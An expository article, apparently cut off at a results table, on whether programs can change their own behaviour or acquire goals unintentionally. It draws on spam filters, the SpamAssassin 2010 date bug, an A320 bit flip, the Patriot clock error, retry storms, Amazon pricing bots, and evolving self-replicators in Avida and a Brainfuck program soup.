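# Whether software can acquire goals or modify itself through unintended interactions with its environment

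## What does it mean for a program to change itself, to learn or to have a goal?

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. The machine's behaviour depends on those instructions, the data the program has stored, the hardware and system software it runs on, and whatever reaches it from outside. A change in any of these can change what the program does, and sometimes no programmer wrote or wanted the change.

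Showing that a program's behaviour can change without anybody planning it does not show that such a change can be directed at something, as learning and purposeful action are. Everyday phrases such as "the program changed itself" tend to blur this distinction.

### Instructions and data in one memory

Nearly every general-purpose computer today is a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data and in the same form, as numbers. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann argued for this design in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report to the US Army. They reasoned that an all-purpose machine must store both numbers and instructions, which they called "orders". If the orders are coded as numbers, and the machine can tell an order from a number, one memory can hold both. A control unit executes the order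 at place *n*, then moves on to place *n* + 1 unless an order sends it elsewhere.

An order that writes a number into memory can therefore write it into another order. Burks and colleagues wanted this ability and gave the example of interpolation, which estimates a value from neighbouring entries in a table. The entries the machine needs depend on a result it has just computed, so the program has to insert their location into the order that will fetch them. They called this a partial substitution, because it replaces only the part of an order that holds a memory location. Self-modification, in which a running program changes its own instructions, was therefore planned as a convenience long before anyone worried about it. The mathematician Alan Turing saw a larger use for it. In a 1947 London lecture, which the essay *The Universal Turing Machine* quotes, he said that he wanted a machine that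 could learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions would make this possible.

Source code is the text a programmer writes, and running code is the version of it that a machine is executing. State is everything a running program has stored, in memory or on disk, that affects what it does next. The runtime is the hardware, operating system, interpreter and libraries that execute the program. The program's environment includes the runtime, other programs and people. Source code, running code, state and the runtime can each change while the others stay the same. For example, a programmer may correct the source code without changing the copies already running, and a new version of a library may alter the results of code that nobody has edited.

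The distinction between state and code is less firm than the distinction between either one and the runtime. In a stored-program machine, a number is an instruction when the control unit fetches it as one. Similarly, a program may read a file of settings or rules and act on it line by line, so that the file works as instructions for the program even though it is data to the processor.

### Three kinds of change in one spam filter

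The simplest change to a program is a change in its state. For example, a web browser stores recently visited pages in a cache so that they load faster on the next visit, but its code stays the same. Other changes alter the program's instructions or the rule by which later changes happen. An ordinary spam filter undergoes all three kinds of change.

Spam filters began with hand-written rules. The programmer Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, reported that looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. He spent about six months on rules of this kind and found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch without flagging more innocent messages. His alternative was to let the filter count words. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 others, Graham computes its spam probability as

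(200/1000) / (3/500 + 200/1000) ≈ 0.971.

For each new message, a statistical spam filter picks the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines those probabilities into one verdict. The filter stores word counts that change as mail arrives, so the same code can pass a message in March that it would have blocked in January. Graham notes in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that such filters compute their probabilities from the mail each user receives, so two people with identical software end up with filters that behave differently.

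A change to a program's instructions is different. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a later version of the filter that treats a word in the subject line as distinct from the same word in the body. In that version, "free" scores about 98% in the subject line and 65% in the body, while the older filter gave it 76% in both. The old code could not have learned this distinction from any amount of mail because it had no place to record it, so Graham had to rewrite the code.

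SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers run, is a mild case of code overwriting code, because people still write the new rules. The filter reads a large set of rules from files, and a companion program called sa-update downloads new rules and replaces the old ones. This example shows why running code needs a different name from code on disk. New rules on disk have no effect on a service that has already loaded the old ones. When the project sent out an urgent correction in 2010, O'Shea (2010), in *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, therefore told administrators to restart the filtering service after the download.

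SpamAssassin also trains itself, and its training settings govern how it later changes. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Plugin AutoLearnThreshold*, a page of the filter's documentation, the program feeds high-scoring and low-scoring messages into its word-counting component without any action by the user. By default, it uses messages scoring below 0.1 as examples of legitimate mail and those scoring above 12.0 as examples of spam, according to *Mail::SpamAssassin::Bayes*. If an administrator lowered the upper threshold to 6, the change would not immediately affect how messages are classified. But the program would train on many more messages, and over the following months its word table would develop differently than it would have under the old setting. In SpamAssassin a person moves these thresholds, but a program that adjusted them based on its own track record would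 be altering how it learns.

As a precaution, the designers made the filter ignore the score from its own word table when it decides whether to train on a message. Otherwise the table's scores would help determine which messages the filter trains on next, and an early mistake could reinforce itself. This would be a feedback loop, in which a program's outputs alter its later inputs.

The idea that a program can change its own rules may sound paradoxical. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked how a machine's rules of operation could change if they should describe how it will react whatever its history. He answered that those rules stay the same and that learning changes only lesser rules with "an ephemeral validity", an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States. In the spam filter, learning changes the probability of "cash" but not the formula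 for computing it. The claim that a program changed its own rules is therefore always about some level of description, and something below that level stays the same, even if it is only the processor's circuits.

### Two senses of "unintended"

An interaction between a program and its environment can be unintended because nobody planned the channel through which the environment influences the program. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. According to the French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Airbus (2025) announced a month later that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet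 needs software fix after incident* (2025) put the number of affected jets at about 6,000. In this mechanism, called a single event upset, one high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The evidence for a bit flip in this case is indirect. Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator and ruled out the other explanations. SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, accepts the bit flip in *Single Event Upset* but disputes that solar particles caused it, because no burst of them was under way that day. It considers a cosmic ray more plausible. The safety engineer Daniels (2026) wrote in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the American investigation was still open in May 2026. He suspected that a recent software release had added a function without enough cross-checking. The remedy was to go back to the previous release, which fits his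 suspicion.

Engineers can foresee input channels that they didn't plan. Nobody designed a flight computer to take input from cosmic rays, but engineers have long known that this can happen and build defences against it. Daniels describes landing-gear software for another Airbus, the A380, that kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

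In other cases the designers planned the channel but not its effect. Years before 2010, a SpamAssassin developer noticed that some spam carried dates far in the future, probably to reach the top of inboxes sorted by date, so he wrote a rule that matched any year from 2010 on. *The SAY2K10 bug* (2010), an article on the Linux news site LWN, explains that developers don't choose the scores of their rules. A tuning program finds the combination of scores that best sorts a large body of old mail. That sample contained almost no legitimate mail from 2010, so the rule looked like an excellent sign of spam and received up to 3.5 points. SpamAssassin treats a message as spam at 5.0 points. On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match every new message, so a message needed as little as 1.5 points from other rules to be treated as spam.

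The rule's whole purpose was to read the date, and that night the date changed but no one edited the installed filters. A November 2008 comment in Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 5852* had warned that the rule would match legitimate mail in 14 months. A developer corrected the source code in June 2009, but the project did not send the correction to users until the trouble had started.

The bug may have had an unplanned effect on the filter's learning as well as its verdicts. Of the rule's scores listed in the same bug record, the two that apply during self-training are 2.075 and 3.384. A clean message that would have scored 0 therefore scored at least 2, but the filter learns from a message as legitimate mail only if it scores below 0.1. On the default settings, an uncorrected filter would have stopped learning from most of the good mail it received.

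### When change counts as learning

The usual definition of machine learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). A program learns if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with experience E (Imperial College London, *Definitions of Machine Learning*). For a program that plays checkers, the measure might be the share of games it wins, and the experience might be practice games. For a spam filter, the task is sorting mail, the measure is the share it sorts correctly, and the experience is the mail it has already seen.

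This definition excludes changes that do not improve performance. A flipped bit changes a program without improving it, and SpamAssassin's filters behaved differently in January 2010 than in December 2009 but did their job worse. The definition does not specify who chooses P, however, so an observer looking back at a change can often find some measure on which it was an improvement. Whether that should count as learning is a question for the philosophical tests of learning and agency. Another definition, listed beside Mitchell's in University of Minnesota Duluth's *Intro to Machine Learning*, treats learning as constructing or modifying representations of experience and does not mention improvement. By that standard, a filter that trains on misleading mail and gets worse has also learned.

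None of these definitions requires understanding. Turing described a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He noted that this does not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. This was one reason he gave little weight to the objection, associated with Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

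### Goals in a weak and a strong sense

In the weak sense, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this sense, because it runs the heater until a cold room reaches about 20 degrees and runs it again if somebody opens a window. The A320's autopilot had one too, and it brought the aircraft back within seconds of the dive. Even a marble in a bowl has one, since it rolls back to the bottom after every push. Weak goals are common, and finding one proves little about the mechanism behind it.

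A route planner does more than a thermostat. It stores a map and a destination, estimates the travel time of various routes, and chooses the one it predicts will arrive soonest. A goal in the strong sense is an outcome that a system represents internally and uses to choose its actions, based on its predictions of which actions will bring that outcome about. If the planner receives data that a bridge thirty miles away has closed, it may pick a different first turn, whereas the thermostat switches on only after the room has cooled.

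The thermostat also represents its outcome, since it stores the number 20, but it has no model of what heating would do and no set of options to compare. It acts on the difference between the stored number and the measured temperature. Some systems surely fall between the thermostat and a program that has both a model and options, but the two can differ without a sharp boundary between them.

Neither sense involves consciousness, and neither depends on where the goal came from. The driver typed in the planner's destination, but the planner would follow the same steps to reach it if a memory fault had put it there. Goals also differ from objectives. An objective is the measure that designers give an optimiser, a process that searches for whatever scores well. SpamAssassin's tuning program had the objective of sorting old mail correctly, but the filter it produced contains a list of scores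 and no representation of that objective.

### Why change alone has no direction

Suppose a filter has twenty rules, each of which can be on or off, and each rule has one setting that is better regardless of the others. All twenty start in the wrong setting, and a fault flips one at random every hour. The filter will keep changing forever, but the average number of rules set correctly will rise to about ten and stay there. The filter may occasionally reach the best setting for all twenty, but the next flip will make one of them wrong again.

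Now suppose the filter is tested after each flip, and the flip is undone if the filter sorts mail worse than before. The flips are still random, but all twenty switches will be right after about 72 trials on average. Guessing all twenty positions at random each time would take about a million. The test is selection, a process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of what they do, and so gives random variation a direction.

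Turing had drawn the same comparison in 1950, likening changes in a learning machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He thought the experimenter would be faster than nature because he could trace a weakness to its cause and guess which change would fix it. He also remarked that most of the programs one could put into a computer would do something senseless or seemingly random. For this reason, variation without selection usually ruins a program.

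Selection can happen without a judge, however, as long as what a variant does affects whether it persists. It favors whatever the process actually rewards, which may not be what the designers want. SpamAssassin's date rule, for example, got its 3.5 points by performing well on mail that would soon be out of date.

The two questions can therefore have different answers in the same case. The A320's flight computer and the SpamAssassin filters both changed their behaviour without anybody planning it, but nothing in either case preserved the change because of its effects or moved the system toward a further outcome. The tuning of the scores did have a direction, but people had set it. For software to acquire a goal by accident, some process, planned or not, would have to favour certain changes over others and so produce a goal, weak or strong, that nobody had chosen.

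## How can a program's behaviour change when nobody edits it?

### State that builds up

A program's behaviour can change simply because it keeps running. For example, a server may need some memory for each request it answers and should release it afterwards. If a bug makes it keep one kilobyte per request, then at 100 requests a second it loses about 360 megabytes an hour, and a machine with 8 gigabytes to spare runs out in less than a day. The code doesn't change during that time, and a ten-minute test would probably have found nothing wrong.

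Engineers call this kind of decline software ageing. Memory leaks are one common cause, and *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server* also lists rounding errors and files that a program opens but never releases.

A rounding error contributed to 28 deaths in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a US Army barracks. The battery's computer cut off a tiny fraction of the time when it converted its clock reading to another number format. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, puts the error at about one part in a million, which came to 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The US Congress's audit office reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) that the battery had run continuously for more than 100 hours. By then the error was large enough to make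 the system search the wrong part of the sky.

The Patriot's designers expected it to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at one location, GAO explains, and the error stays very small over that time. Two weeks before the attack, the Army learned from Israeli data that accuracy fell after eight hours of continuous running. The Army corrected the software, but according to GAO the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

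Restarting the battery would have reset both its clock and the error to zero. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed deliberately stopping long-running programs and restarting them from a clean state. A server would restart at its quietest hour, and a program in the middle of a long calculation would restart from a saved checkpoint. They tried this at the telephone company AT&T, on systems including one that collected billing data. The interval between restarts is hard to choose because, as Hiroshima University's *When should long-running software be restarted?* explains, restarting too early interrupts a healthy service, while waiting too long lets the program fail first.

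A restart helps only if the problem is in memory. If a program saves faulty data to a file and reads the file when it starts, the problem survives the restart.

### The same code on a different machine

In his 1994 lecture *Software Aging*, the computer scientist Parnas used the same term for something slower. Embedded Artistry's *Software Aging* condenses his account into two causes: software fails to keep up with a changing environment, and people damage it with ill-informed changes. The first can happen without anyone editing the program, because a change in the runtime alone can cause it.

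The programmer Dan Schmidt gives an example in *The dangers of self-modifying code* (2011). In 1991 he joined the company that was making *Ultima Underworld*, a 3D dungeon exploration game. He received a PC with a new 80486 processor, the fastest machine in the office, but the game did not work on it at all.

The cause was the texture mapper, the part of the game that painted surfaces such as walls. It ran a short loop over and over, and the loop needed a value that stayed the same during each run but differed between runs. An ordinary program would look the value up on every pass. To save time, the texture mapper looked it up once and wrote it directly into the loop's own instructions, in place of a constant. This is nearly the trick that Burks and colleagues had planned for in 1946. On Schmidt's account, it failed on the 486 in four steps:

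1. The processor read the loop's instructions from main memory and kept a copy in its instruction cache, a small and fast store on the chip.
2. Before the next run of the loop, the texture mapper wrote a new value over the constant in main memory.
3. The processor started the loop again, found the instructions in its cache, and did not go back to main memory for them.
4. It therefore executed the old copy with the old constant, and every later update had no effect either.

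Schmidt was recalling a diagnosis from twenty years earlier, and the cache may not be the whole explanation. Processors of that generation also read a few instructions ahead of the one they were executing, and those copies could become outdated in the same way. In either case, the program modified itself in main memory as its author intended, but the processor executed the old instructions. The author had relied on the processor to fetch each instruction afresh. Earlier processors did so, but the 486 used stored copies to run faster.

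### Input that works as a program

Data from outside can also be run as instructions. Shellshock, disclosed in September 2014, was a flaw in bash, a program that runs typed commands on many servers. Bash also receives environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program passes to another program when starting it. *Security of complex systems* (2014), a blog post, explains that bash automatically executed variables with certain values, although nobody had invoked them. The post calls bash a scapegoat because the flaw looks minor in bash alone. It became dangerous because other programs, including some web servers, passed text from strangers to bash in these variables.

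Bash is designed to run commands, but input can also come to work as a program inside software that was never meant to run programs. Security researchers call this a "weird machine". For example, the programmer of a document viewer imagines a modest number of conditions it can be in, such as having no file open or showing page 3. The computer's memory can hold vastly more combinations of values than that, and a bug may let an unusual file push the viewer into one the programmer never imagined.

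The processor keeps running after that point, applying the viewer's ordinary instructions to values they were not written for. The results make no sense to the programmer, but they are still determined, so each further piece of the file has a definite effect on the viewer's state. Someone who works out those effects can use the pieces of the file as instructions and write programs with them. This turns the viewer into a computer that nobody designed, without changing its source code.

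Weird machines show that unplanned behaviour can be elaborate and serve a purpose, but that purpose comes from the person who wrote the file. A file damaged at random would be far more likely to crash the viewer than to make it do anything useful.

### Parts that work alone and fail together

Programs can misbehave in combination even when each one works as its designers intended. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul describes emergent behaviour as behaviour of a complex system that is hard to predict from its components. He expected unwanted emergent behaviour to increase as software grew more connected. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2015) takes the examples of unwanted synchronisation and oscillation from him.

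LibreTexts' *War Stories*, a collection of surprises in network design, describes a network shaped like a tree. A message for everyone travels up to the root, which sends it back down every branch. If somebody unplugs a cable, ordinary physics makes the signal bounce off the open end, and it returns looking like a new message on its way up. The nearest node correctly forwards it to the root, the root sends it down again, and the message circulates as fast as the network can carry it.

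In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist Rushby says that such failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, though he allows that in very complicated systems it may help to treat them as a different kind of failure. The cable case supports him, since anyone who knew both facts could have worked out the result.

Retries can cause a more damaging pattern. Programs on a network usually resend a request if no answer arrives in time, which is sensible when a message has been lost. But when a passing event overloads a system, the system's own reaction, such as these retries, can keep it overloaded after the event has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*.

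Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a small model of a retry storm in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A second program resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The system recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests grows without limit, even though demand has returned to 30.

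The difference depends on the length of the queue. The server needs four steps to work through 140 requests. If the queue is shorter than that, answers arrive before the timers run out, and the server's spare capacity of 5 requests per step gradually clears the queue. If the queue is longer, each new request is still waiting when its timer expires, so it goes out a second time. The server then receives about 60 requests per step but can handle only 35. The queue grows, the same requests go out a third and a fourth time, and the server uses more and more of its capacity to answer duplicates.

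Operators accept this risk because a system with little spare capacity is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. If a cache in front of it answers 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

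The same researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Most of the cases with a known duration lasted for hours, and the longest lasted over three days. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade fitted the pattern. The researchers were looking for this pattern and had to use judgement where reports were vague, so their count shows that it recurs in serious outages but is weak evidence of its share of failures in general.

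Huang and colleagues traced the Twitter case to garbage collection, the process by which a running program finds and frees memory it no longer needs, rather than to retries. During a test at peak load, requests piled up and filled the memory, so garbage collection took more of the processor's time, which slowed the requests and made more of them pile up. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept falling. The service recovered only when they restarted it. Restarting worked for the same reason it does with software ageing, because it cleared the stored data that the loop depended on.

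Researchers disagree about what is essential to metastable failure. Earlier work treated it as overload that sustains itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is only a symptom, and that the fault is a cycle in which adjustments meant to stabilise each component destabilise another. They report an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers oscillated, which the earlier description does not cover. In their retry model, the failure also disappears if the server answers original requests before repeated ones, even though demand and capacity stay the same. The engineer Brooker (2021) praised the original paper on metastable failure but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers have long known about such problems.

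An overloaded system of this kind meets the weak definition of a goal, within limits, because it reaches the same condition after quite different triggers and can stay there while operators try to move it out. Meeting this definition doesn't mean that the servers want to be overloaded.

### A $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a second copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

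Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, watched the two prices for days and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

A price that grows by 27% a day doubles about every three days. Eisen did not see the climb begin, but a new copy might plausibly have started at $100. After ten rounds it would cost about $1,080, and after 52 rounds

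$100 × 1.2684⁵² ≈ $23.4 million.

On 18 April the higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath was apparently undercutting its competitor slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a price high enough to cover the purchase. Prices rise if the two factors multiply to more than 1 and fall if they multiply to less, but neither seller could tell which would happen from its own rule. If one seller sets its price at 0.9983 times the other's, any markup above about 0.17% by the other makes prices rise.

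This is a feedback loop that runs through the environment. Each program's output was a public web page that the other program used as input. Unlike some later pricing programs, neither learned from its sales, and the two multiplications they applied stayed the same throughout.

### Why such behaviour is hard to foresee

*Towards a Theory of Bugs*, a 2026 essay by Stephen Wolfram, offers a general explanation. It examines Turing machines, idealised computers that move along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a small table of rules. One of them, with three internal states and two symbols, appears to add 1 to any number it receives. It gives correct answers from 0 to 6, but for 7 it gives 9 instead of 8.

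The machine fails at 7 because 7 is 111 in binary, and whenever a number ends in three 1s, the machine makes extra movements on its way back along the tape and writes wrong digits. Other machines of the same size are correct up to 14 and fail at 15. One four-state machine is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Wolfram found these machines by searching all possible rule tables, so no programmer's mistake caused the errors. Each machine followed its rules exactly, and he points out that a machine has a bug only relative to someone's description of what it should do, such as "adds 1".

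Wolfram attributes such surprises to what he calls computational irreducibility. For many programs, even tiny ones, the only way to find out what the program will do is to run it. A tester who has tried a thousand inputs may therefore know little about how the program will handle the next one. In one of his examples, an expression in a very simple formal language is still changing size erratically after 100,000 steps, but halts after 137,356,329.

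Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to everything about a program, but particular properties may still be easy to establish. For one machine that really does add 1, he formally proves that it does so for every possible input. He also shows that one of his complicated-looking programs must always settle down, because a simple boundary keeps closing in on the complicated part.

Irreducibility explains less about the engineering failures than its generality suggests. The Patriot's clock error grew at a constant rate. The tipping point of the simplified retry storm can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic, and Eisen could predict the sellers' prices to five significant digits once he had both factors. These failures were hard to foresee mainly because nobody had all the relevant facts. Profnath did not know bordeebook's rule, the texture mapper's programmer did not have a 486, and the Patriot's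 designers did not know that a crew would leave it running for four days.

Real services lie somewhere between the two sorts of difficulty. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. This approach relies on much of a service's behaviour being predictable, but an engineer still has to build the model and refine it step by step.

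### What keeps a change in place

Random flips improved the imaginary twenty-switch filter only once a test undid the harmful ones. These engineering failures involved no such test. Leaked memory stays occupied because nothing frees it. The Patriot's error would have grown at the same rate if the battery had hit every target, and the two booksellers' programs would have raised their prices by the same factors whether or not anybody bought the book.

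The retry storm comes closest to an exception, because the overload's own effects keep it going. But selection needs competing variants, and a retry storm is a single condition that sustains itself. It doesn't change the rule for resending requests, and a system that has been through ten storms is no better at anything, including staying overloaded, than it was before the first.

The Army's corrected tracking software and the scheduled restarts at AT&T did last because of what they achieved, but in both cases people had noticed a problem and chosen the remedy.

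## Can damaged or random code turn into something that works?

### How often hardware corrupts data

The overloaded servers and the booksellers' programs ran undamaged code. Hardware faults can change the code itself, since a bit can flip in a program's instructions as well as in its data.

Memory errors are common across a large fleet of machines. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* covers most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Each year, about a third of the machines and over 8% of the memory modules had at least one error that the hardware could correct. Among modules with any errors, the worst 20% produced over 94% of the total. Cosmic rays would hit modules more or less at random, so this concentration points to physical defects, such as a memory cell that no longer holds its value.

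Very few of these errors reach a program. Servers store extra check bits alongside their data and use them to find and restore a flipped bit. If too many bits have flipped to be corrected, Google shuts the machine down and replaces the module. About 1.3% of machines had such an error in a year. A computer without check bits may crash, or it may keep running with the wrong data.

A processor can also compute a wrong result without reporting an error, so that a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, whereas the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 in every million silently corrupt data in this way. In tests of processors known to be bad,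 the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Corrupted data is therefore routine in a large data centre, though it rarely affects any one program.

### What random edits do to a program

Random changes to code can leave a program working, though programmers tend to think of code as brittle. In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) randomly copied, deleted or swapped statements or machine instructions in 22 programs, ranging from short sorting routines to web servers. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed every test, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. A program's mutational robustness is the share of random changes that leave its behaviour intact.

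Poor tests do not seem to explain why edited programs kept passing. The researchers edited only code that the tests ran, and for the four sorting routines, whose tests exercised every instruction, an average of 26.7% of edited versions still passed. They also examined 35 surviving versions of one routine, bubble sort, by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal values that did not affect the result, and six did some redundant work.

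Weak tests do let more altered programs pass, though. When bubble sort only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of the altered versions passed. More than half of them must therefore have finished with a wrong answer.

These edits were less disruptive than hardware faults, so the percentages don't apply to memory errors. Each edit moved, repeated or removed a whole statement or instruction that a programmer or compiler had produced, whereas a flipped bit can create an instruction that was never in the program.

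Random edits occasionally make damaged code work better. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each, without using the tests that would have revealed the bugs. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed those tests. But nobody can tell a repaired variant from the thousands that still contain the bug without running a test that exposes it.

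### Why harmless edits do not add up

In another experiment, the same researchers applied random edits one after another to a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines, discarding every version that failed. After 250 edits, they still had programs that sorted correctly. Without this filtering, if each edit has a 36.8% chance of being harmless, ten edits in a row will all be harmless about once in 22,000 attempts, and 250 in a row practically never.

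Discarding failures keeps the program sorting but doesn't move it toward doing anything else. That requires some changes to be better than others. The imaginary filter with twenty switches improved quickly because each switch helped by itself, but many functions are useless until several parts are in place.

Suppose a new function needs five particular changes, each of which turns up once in 1,000 random edits. If each change is useful by itself and the process keeps it, about 5,000 edits are enough. If the changes are useful only together and the process keeps no partial sets, all five must occur in the same attempt, which takes about 1,000⁵, or a million billion, attempts. Harmless changes may persist by chance and shorten the wait, but later edits can also undo them.

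Copying also helps, because a population of programs can lose thousands of members to bad edits and continue from the rest, while one bad edit can ruin a program with no copies. If a useful variant copies itself, later edits have many more chances to build on it.

### Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) combined copying, errors and selection in Avida, a software platform that hosts a population of self-replicators, which are programs that produce working copies of themselves when run. They started each population from one self-replicator, 50 instructions long, that could not perform any of the functions the experiment rewarded.

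Programs in Avida copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. A program runs faster if it performs any of nine logic functions on numbers it takes in. The simplest functions double its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplies it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, although no single error could have given the original program even the simplest of the nine functions. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU alone has 19 instructions. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function.

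Programs sometimes lost fitness before EQU appeared. In that same population, the error just before EQU appeared had disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this error, EQU disappeared, so that particular solution had depended on it.

All 23 successful populations had evolved several simpler functions before EQU, but no particular one was essential. When Lenski and colleagues withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. They report that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones, provided that selection also favoured the simpler ones.

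Selection also kept EQU in place once it existed, because programs that lost it ran more slowly and their competitors displaced them. In the closely studied population, undoing any one of the more than two dozen mutations that produced EQU would have destroyed it.

Avida's experimenters supplied both a working replicator and a table of rewards. Two older systems, Tierra and Coreworld, had no such rewards. In Tierra, simple programs had time to run and could change nearby memory. They began from a hand-written replicator and developed "parasites" that exploited other replicators. In Coreworld, many programs ran in parallel in one shared memory, and two-instruction replicators often took over. A longer replicator that the researchers added by hand died out because of its own copying errors.

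### A soup of random programs

At Google, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with neither a replicator nor rewards. Their main experiment, which they call a primordial soup, goes as follows:

1. Fill the soup with 2¹⁷, or 131,072, programs of 64 random bytes each.
2. Pair the programs at random and join each pair into one program of 128 bytes.
3. Run the joined program from its first byte until it ends or has read 8,192 characters.
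4. Cut the result in half and return both halves to the soup.
5. Change a small share of the bytes at random and start the next round, or epoch.

The programs are in a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, and the others do nothing. Instructions and data lie on the same tape, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. No program receives a score, and the number of programs never changes.

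In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup's contents, because a soup full of copies shrinks to a much smaller file than a soup of random bytes.

Takeovers happened about as often when the researchers switched off the random changes in step 5. They were also rare early on, and only 3 soups in 1,000 had been taken over after 128 epochs. The researchers concluded that replicators mostly arise because programs modify themselves and each other.

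### How one replicator copies itself

One of the replicators from these runs does its copying with five characters:

`[{.>]`

The language has a read head and a write head, two markers that can move along the joined tape. Both start at position 0, the first byte of the first program.

- `{` moves the write head one place to the left. From place 0 it goes round to place 127, at the far end of the partner.
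- `.` copies the byte under the read head to the place under the write head.
- `>` moves the read head one place to the right.
- `]` sends execution back to the `[` unless the byte now under the read head is zero.

Each pass copies one byte. After 64 passes, which take a few hundred steps, the read head has crossed the whole first program and the write head has overwritten the whole partner. The copy is reversed because the heads move in opposite directions, but this replicator is a palindrome, with `[[{.>]-]` at its start and `]-]>.{[[` at its end, so the reversed copy is identical to the original. When the two halves separate, the soup contains two copies of the replicator.

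Whether or not a replicator has a goal, nothing in the loop represents copying as an outcome to achieve. Replicators spread because each successful copy replaces another program, and nothing evaluates the programs to decide which ones survive.

A new replicator often dies out before it can spread. If it ends up on the right-hand side of a pair, the other program's code runs first and may destroy it. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one working replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

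They also traced every byte's history in one run. The first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355 but could not handle zeros, which end a loop like the one above. Zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of replicators took over.

### The correction of 2026

In July 2026 a team that included two of the same researchers revised part of this account. The 2024 experiment had detected replicators only once they filled the soup, so it could not distinguish a replicator's appearance from its spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a direct test. They join a program to random noise, run the pair, join the resulting copy to fresh noise, and repeat this for five generations. They run several trials in parallel and count the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

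This test let them compare the soup with random sampling, in which programs never interact. They used a slightly different version of the language and measured the average number of programs they had to test to find one replicator.

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Sampling all byte values equally | 29 million |
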